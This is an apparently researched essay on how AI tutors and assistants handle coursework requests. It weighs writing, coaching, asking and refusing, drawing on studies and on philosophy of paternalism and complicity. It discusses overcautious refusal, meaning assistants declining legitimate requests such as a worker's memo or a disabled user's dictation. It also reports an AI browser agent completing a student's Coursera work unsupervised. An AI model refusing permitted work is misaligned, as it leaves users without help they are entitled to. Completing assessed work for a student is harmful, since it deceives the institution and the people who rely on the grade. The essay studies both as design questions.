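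If ChatGPT can stop following a student's preferred teaching style, it might also stop following an instruction to withhold answers, though Annie didn't report that. When OpenAI launched study mode, it warned that relying on written instructions would cause some inconsistent behaviour.

Laura Yeager, an elementary-school principal in Oklahoma, liked the emphasis on critical thinking but doubted it would stop students who wanted a shortcut, because they could use many other AI programs. She also said she wouldn't use it if she were still teaching.

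### When to help and when to hold back

Designers of tutoring software were working on this problem long before ChatGPT. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University named it the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. A student who gets too little help may waste an hour on a misunderstanding or give up, but with too much help she doesn't practise the thinking she needed to. The right amount depends on what she already knows, so it changes as she learns.

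It is hard to judge the right amount of help from how well students do while they are getting it. Shapiro and Lindemann cite experiments by Roediger and Karpicke in which some students reread a passage and others practised recalling it. Rereading could produce better results straight away, but students who practised recall remembered more later. A designer who tested students only at the end of a session might therefore choose the less effective method.

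Many older tutoring programs gave hints in a fixed order, starting with a general pointer and ending with the answer. Some students clicked straight through to the last hint. Ryan Baker and colleagues called this "gaming the system", a term that also covered guessing until the software accepted an answer. In 2004 they reported that students who often gamed the system scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after accounting for their prior knowledge. Other ways of wasting time in class had a much weaker link with learning.

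Like the MIT students who copied their homework, the students who gamed the system may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure. Benjamin Shih and colleagues also later found signs that some students stopped to study the last hint, which gave the answer, as a worked example and learned from it. The people who improved by reading a finished cover letter may have done something similar.

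Designers of newer AI tutors face the same choice. Shapiro and Lindemann describe CourseChat, a tutor with 435 prepared multiple-choice questions for business students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada. A student can ask for a hint that doesn't reveal the answer, or skip the question and see the explanation. She could therefore read all 435 explanations without attempting a question. Shapiro and Lindemann haven't measured whether students learn from CourseChat, but they suggest studying how students request hints and how well students solve problems unaided.

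A tutor can also withhold too much. When Yeager asked ChatGPT for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*, it asked her to consider the relationships between the characters and the meaning of certain events. She approved, and the response probably suits someone who knows the book. A pupil who had lost track of the plot might have needed a summary first, like the beginners in Gil's experiment.

A chatbot can base a hint on the mistake a student has just made, which older software with a fixed list of hints can't do. But a student using the older software in class couldn't easily ask another program for the answer.

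### Agents that complete the course

Study modes work only if the student is there to answer the questions. An AI agent that controls a web browser can open a course, answer the quizzes and move on to the next unit while the student does something else.

In October 2025, someone posted a video of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, completing work for a Coursera course. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied on social media, "Absolutely don't do this," but his reply didn't stop the browser from completing coursework.

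OpenAI's rules for agents mainly address a different danger, that an agent will do something the user didn't want. The 2025 edition required agents to stay within limits agreed with the user and to take particular care over actions that are hard to undo. A student who says "finish module 4 before midnight" has set clear limits, and an agent that completes the module stays within them. It might ask before submitting a graded quiz, since she may not be able to retake it, but it can submit the quiz once she agrees.

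The 2026 revision added a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America. A university's rule against outsourcing coursework could plausibly count as such a norm. But an agent would have to know about the rule to follow it, and users can override most of OpenAI's defaults by asking.

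## How should an assistant respond when the user would learn from doing the task?

An AI assistant should usually write a memo for a worker, coach a student through a graded essay, and ask one question when it can't tell which situation it is in. Outright refusal rarely works well, because a refused student can go to another chatbot and many people who ask for essays aren't cheating. Refusal makes more sense when a school controls the tool, or when the user has said she will break the rules by submitting the text.

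These conclusions depend on values as well as evidence. Someone who thinks adults should get whatever lawful help they ask for will want less coaching, and someone who worries most about worthless degrees will want more refusals.

### A text, a skill or a grade

Suppose three people ask an assistant for 1,500 words on whether rich countries should pay for carbon capture. A charity worker needs a briefing for her director, so only the finished text matters to her. A retired engineer wants to get better at arguing about climate policy, and he would learn little from being handed an essay. A student wants a grade. Her case is the hardest because the grade is meant to be evidence of a skill, and she could submit the text and get the grade without having that skill.

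*Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2024) gives an example in which nothing is lost by handing over the writing. A university employee uploads her boarding passes and hotel receipts, has ChatGPT write the travel report she needs for reimbursement, and checks it for errors. A philosophy paper is different because nobody needs the paper itself. A philosophy teacher writing for the Prindle Institute (2025) reports that students typically draft their own work and then have AI make it more professional, although the course is about learning to think well, not sounding professional.

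One student may want all three things. Aylsworth and Castro use the philosopher Thi Nguyen's term "value capture" to describe a simple measure crowding out richer goals. For example, a student arrives at university hoping to grow as a person, but the pressure to graduate and find work leaves her caring only about her average grade. A survey cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found that 54% of STEM college students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. An assistant therefore can't infer much about what a user wants from knowing that she is a student.

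### Five possible responses

Designers often assume that an assistant must either do what the user asks or override the request. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on chatbots and distressed users, criticizes this view for leaving the responses in between largely unspecified. For coursework, there are at least three such responses.

The assistant can simply write the essay, and the best argument for this is that it respects the user. *SIGMA* (2026), which includes a set of principles for a model's behaviour, holds that users are intelligent adults who live with the consequences of their own decisions. On this view, withholding help because they might not handle it well is disrespectful and usually mistaken. Writing the essay also helps everyone who had a good reason to ask.

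An assistant can write the essay and add a remark, for example that the student will probably remember little of an argument she didn't build. This gives her information she may lack without taking away any options. But the remark comes with the finished essay, when she has the least reason to read it, and students will soon stop noticing a remark that appears under every essay.

It makes sense for an assistant to ask what a task is for, because only the user knows. ACTE's *When AI Says Go Ahead …* (2025) proposes that assistants recognise coursework and ask what the student has tried. Someone using the assistant for work can say so in a few words. Students can lie, but some won't, and a student who has to type "it's not for a course" has at least noticed that she is lying.

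Coaching helps the student without doing the part of the task that teaches her. The best evidence for it is Bastani's experiment, in which a tutor that withheld answers avoided nearly all the harm of an ordinary chatbot. How the tutor coaches also matters. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts three tutors given the same request. The first answers and makes the decision for the learner. The second asks questions and never relents. The third gives more support when the learner gets stuck and less once she makes progress, and it builds on choices she has already made.

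Finally, the assistant can refuse. If it writes the essay, it takes part in whatever the student does with it, and it can avoid that completely only by refusing or by coaching the student without ever writing the essay. A refusal can also teach the student something. *EduGuardBench* (2025), a test of AI models acting as teachers, gives its top rating to refusals that explain why the request is wrong and ideally offer an honest alternative.

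Models could probably refuse more requests that involve clear wrongdoing without refusing many innocent ones. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found that models could often recognise misconduct when asked about it, yet still helped with it. Two methods made them refuse more of these requests, with only a small rise in refusals of harmless ones. Coursework is harder because the same essay request may come from a student who is cheating or from someone who needs the essay for their job, whereas inventing research data is wrong whoever asks for it.

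### May an adult choose not to learn?

An assistant looks paternalistic if, for the user's own good, it refuses a task or coaches the user instead of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only in the belief that it will be good for them.

An assistant that refuses to write a student's essay so that she learns more is clearly acting for her own good and without her consent. It's less clear whether the refusal interferes with her liberty. She can still write the essay herself, and a friend who declined to write it for her wouldn't take away her freedom. But a few companies supply most of the assistants people use, and if all of them declined, she would have noticeably fewer options. If a company refuses because the essay would deceive a teacher, the refusal isn't paternalistic.

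Philosophers also distinguish "weak" paternalists, who would stop people from choosing means that defeat their own goals, from "strong" paternalists, who would also correct the goals. Suppose a student who wants to become a historian outsources every history essay. Coaching her serves a goal she already has. If her classmate doesn't care about history and is taking the course because his degree requires it, coaching him for his own good means deciding that he ought to care. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* makes a related distinction between judging someone's choice by her own deeper values and judging it by an outside standard.

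Many students seem to want to learn when they stop to think about it. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) analysed 49 essays on whether AI changes what it means to learn, written by pupils at three Swiss schools (median age 17). In 80% of the essays, pupils linked reliance on AI to thinking less. In 53%, they described AI that would support their thinking, for example by asking critical questions without giving the answer. However, pupils writing a school essay on that question may say what they think teachers like to hear.

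Students want something different when they have a task to finish. In a survey in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68% of students preferred direct help, while 62% of educators preferred indirect help. Yet the students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) said they preferred hints when stuck and rarely wanted a direct answer. The same student can want hints at one time and an answer at another. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that a student still working through a problem may welcome a guiding question, while one who has been stuck for hours may just need the answer.

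This evidence supports making coaching the default and letting students opt out easily. Economists call this a nudge, which changes what people tend to do without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of employers who enrol workers in a pension automatically and let them opt out. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a mathematics tutor that works this way. It asks guiding questions first but gives the solution to a student who keeps typing "Give me the answer".

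Aylsworth and Castro think students have a moral duty to write their own humanities papers. Their argument starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that we must respect our own ability to choose and pursue goals. Writing a paper on whether it is wrong to eat meat, for example, lets a student practise weighing reasons and get an expert's comments on her thinking. Such chances are rare after university, so passing one up without a good reason shows that she isn't committed to developing that ability. They compare her to a swimmer who is awake and free but skips the pool because she doesn't feel like it.

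The argument that students have a duty to develop their judgement still applies when a teacher allows AI, unlike the argument that using it is cheating. *Using AI, Using Humanity* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2026) defends the duty against Martin Sticker's *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026). By Aylsworth and Castro's summary, Sticker objects that the duty seems to oblige every student to specialise in the humanities. Their original version already left room for choice, since it requires students to develop their judgement only sometimes and to some extent. It also applies only to worthwhile assignments on which the student gets real feedback.

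Even if this argument is right, the student owes the duty to herself, and it doesn't follow that a software company may enforce it. An assistant could mention the argument, but it usually can't know whether the assignment is worthwhile or whether anyone will comment on the student's work.

### When other people rely on the grade

A student's freedom to choose what she learns doesn't include misleading others about it. A hospital that hires a nurse relies on her pharmacology grade, and so do her patients. Classmates who wrote their own essays may lose a scholarship to someone who didn't. *SIGMA* limits respect for users to matters that are "legitimately theirs to decide", and whether to obtain a false qualification isn't one of those matters.

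The student does the deceiving when she submits the essay, so what matters for the assistant is how much blame attaches to helping. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, developed a framework for this, which the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* presents as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

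A helper is responsible only if it acts voluntarily, knows it is contributing and knows the act is wrong. Its contribution is larger when the help is essential and comes late in the chain of events. Blaming an AI model may make no sense, but people can blame the company that decides how the model responds.

An assistant that writes a student's essay contributes a lot, since she may only have to add her name. The company's knowledge of how the work will be used varies most. If a user asks for a memo and secretly submits it for a course, nobody at the company could have known, so the company bears almost no responsibility or blame. If she writes that her course bans AI and she needs something she can hand in, the company can't claim it didn't know. But it still doesn't share her purpose the way an essay mill does when it promises an essay that will pass a plagiarism check.

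Lepora and Goodin also accept that helping with a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. That exception rarely covers writing the essay. If the aim is to rescue a student in difficulty, coaching or advice on asking for an extension is usually enough.

### "She will only get it elsewhere"

The most common practical objection to refusing is that the student will ask another chatbot. Governments defend arms sales the same way. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen quotes a British foreign secretary who, after Hong Kong police used British tear gas on protesters, said the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen calls this the "inconsequence argument". An essay mill could also use it, and every AI company could use it at once by citing the others.

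If a competitor would have made the same sale, people who judge actions only by their results have to accept the argument that selling makes no difference. Others can reply that profiting from harming someone is still wrong. Christensen also points out that a seller should check the evidence beforehand instead of assuming that the sale makes no difference. AI companies could test how many students go elsewhere after being refused.

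Even judged only by its results, one more AI-written essay may do harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover in which a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice a single missing bean, but together the bandits leave them all without lunch, so Glover blames each bandit for the loss of one lunch. Similarly, a hundred thousand AI-written essays might change what employers think of a degree, and each would contribute a share of that harm even though no single essay would change an employer's opinion.

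### Who else gets refused

An assistant that refuses anything resembling coursework fails people who have other reasons for asking, and implies that they are cheating. A teacher may want a mediocre essay for her class to criticise, and a consultant's request for a report on market entry can look exactly like a business-school assignment.

Disabled users could lose more. Someone who finds typing painful may dictate her ideas and have an assistant turn them into paragraphs. Aylsworth and Castro's definition of writing partly supports her claim to have written the result. They note that Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* and still wrote it, because the ideas and the words were his. If the assistant only transcribes and tidies, the work is hers. The more wording it supplies, the weaker her claim, but her school may have agreed to this help as an adjustment for her disability.

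Second-language writers face a similar problem. A teacher interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) described a student, Alice, whose work a detector had scored as 98% AI-generated. Alice said she had written it in Chinese, translated it with Google Translate and put it through Grammarly. If that is true, the thinking was hers, and an assistant that refused to translate her essay would have protected very little learning. Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, argues that the question for writers like her is about learning, and that a choice between "permitted" and "cheating" misses it. In a language course, though, writing the English may be what she is supposed to learn.

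### When does refusing pay?

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities for any assistant. Let p be the chance that a request is for assessed work that the student should do herself, and s the chance that a refused student gets it elsewhere. L is the harm prevented if she does the work after all, and C is the cost of a refusal to a legitimate user. Compared with simply writing the text, refusal pays only if:

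p(1 − s)L > (1 − p)C

The left side is the harm a refusal prevents on average, and the right side is the trouble the refusal causes. The table shows two worked cases, with L and C in arbitrary units.

| | Plain essay request to a general assistant | Pasted assignment in a school's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| p (assessed work) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| s (goes elsewhere) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| L (harm prevented) | 10 | 10 |
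| C (cost to a legitimate user) | 3 | 3 |
| p(1 − s)L | 0.5 | 6.65 |
| (1 − p)C | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Does refusal beat writing it? | No | Yes |

With the general assistant, refusal would beat writing the essay only if p were above 75%. In the school's tool, 30% would be enough.

People disagree about the size of L. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes teachers who insist that students write without AI and are returning to handwritten, supervised essays. It also describes technology executives who consider rejecting AI educational malpractice. If future graduates seldom need to write unaided, L is smaller, but the harm to people who rely on today's grades remains.

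Responses between refusing and writing the assignment can do better than either. Suppose the general assistant asks one question, and this persuades only one in ten students to do their own work, the same share as a refusal would. It prevents the same 0.5 units of harm. But answering the question harms a legitimate user by perhaps 0.1 units, instead of 3 for a refusal, so the total harm to legitimate users is 0.05 and the net benefit is 0.45, compared with a net harm of 1.0 from refusing.

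Coaching could do even better if more students stay. Suppose 30% stay and gain 80% of what they would have gained by working alone, and a legitimate user loses 0.5 units before she explains that she just needs the text. The net benefit is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.95. If only 10% stay, it falls to 0.15, which is still better than refusing or writing the essay.

### How many students leave a coach?

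The best evidence on this comes from *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 132 students in an introductory programming course to one of four tutors, all of which withheld complete solutions. Two tutors only asked questions and two gave brief explanations. In each pair, one tutor had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had only the chat.

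15% of the students said they had used another chatbot during the tasks. The share was 23% for the questioning tutor that could see their code and 9% to 15% for the other three, a difference that could easily be chance. Students also rated that tutor lowest for helping them finish, at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 or more for the others. Most who used another chatbot complained of inadequate guidance. One called the tutor "super rigid", and another described a chatbot that kept answering questions with more questions.

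Real coursework would probably drive more students away from the tutor, because the students in this study earned only a little extra credit for taking part and had a week to finish. The analysis also left out students who never used the tutor, some of whom may have gone straight to another chatbot.

The students who liked their tutor least were also the least likely to explain a bug fully afterwards, though again this could be chance. So a coach that explains may keep more students using it than one that only asks questions, without teaching them less. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) warns that a tutor that refuses too often sends students back to chatbots without guardrails, which recreates the harm the tutor was meant to prevent.

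### Three requests

A student pastes in: "How far was the British government responsible for deaths in the Irish famine? 2,000 words, 40 marks, due Friday." The marks and deadline are the kind of cues that Chegg's experts ignored, and they make p very high. If p is 0.95, refusing is better than writing the essay even when nine in ten refused students go elsewhere (0.95 against 0.15). Coaching should be better still. The assistant could say that this looks like a marked assignment, then ask what the course allows and which answer she favours so far. It could then explain the relief schemes, help her compare two sources and comment on each paragraph she writes.

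The assistant should adapt to the student's reply. If the course allows AI-written text, or this is an old exam question and she wants a model answer to study, the assistant can write one. If she says that AI is banned and asks for the essay anyway, it should decline to write it but keep helping in ways the course permits. If she has three hours left and nothing written, it should help her plan a shorter, plainer essay she can finish instead of asking a long series of questions. If a student lies about the rules, she will get her essay, but she then bears most of the blame.

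When a worker asks for a one-page memo explaining to shareholders why profits fell, the assistant should write it and limit any questions to the profits. The worker could really be an accounting student with an authentic assignment, meaning one that imitates workplace tasks. If the chance of that is 5%, refusing prevents 0.05 units of harm and causes 2.85. If she says she is a trainee who wants to learn to write these memos herself, she wants the skill as well as the text, so the assistant might offer to comment on her first attempt.

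Another student uploads a draft and asks for the strongest objections to it. The assistant should give them, because she has already chosen her points and argued for them. It should identify the sentence each objection challenges and let her write the replies, since that teaches her the most.

Aylsworth and Castro would be stricter, because they think undergraduates should generally avoid chatbots even for brainstorming or rephrasing awkward sentences. This is partly because small legitimate uses make larger illegitimate ones easier to excuse, and students are good at deceiving themselves about the difference. That is a good reason for a teacher to ban AI from a particular assignment, but a weaker one for an assistant to refuse a student who wants criticism of a draft she has written, because she is then likely to get less criticism rather than more practice. The assistant can reduce the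 risk by asking her to guess the main objection first.

### When the school has set rules or the user is a child

A school's rule on AI use removes much of the assistant's guesswork. If the teacher permits AI drafting, nobody is deceived, and the assistant has little reason to be stricter than the teacher. If the instructions the user pastes forbid AI, ACTE suggests that the assistant point this out, decline to give a direct solution and offer to review the concepts. Some teachers' bans would also cover reviewing concepts, so the assistant should follow the rule's wording when it can see it.

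A school can also set fixed limits in its own tool. The tutor described in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* bases the amount of help it allows on the student's record, regardless of what she types, so she can't persuade it to give more. Only an instructor can unlock the full solution. This would be heavy-handed in a general assistant, but a school has authority over its courses that a software company lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a philosophy department's compulsory logic course as an example of a requirement that may be paternalistic, and many people accept such requirements.

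The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Stuart Mill the view that anyone who interferes with a sane adult for her own good must justify the interference, while with a child, anyone who objects to the interference must justify the objection. An assistant can therefore coach a 12-year-old by default, without first finding evidence that she wants to learn fractions. Restricting her choice now may also give her more choices later, since a child who never learns algebra can't enter some careers she hasn't yet heard of.

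A child still needs answers sometimes. She is more likely than an undergraduate to lack the knowledge needed to answer a guiding question, and she may give up sooner. After two failed attempts, she will probably learn more from a worked example followed by a similar problem than from a third hint. Her parents and teachers should be able to adjust the limits, because they may know that she is ill, far behind or only checking an answer.
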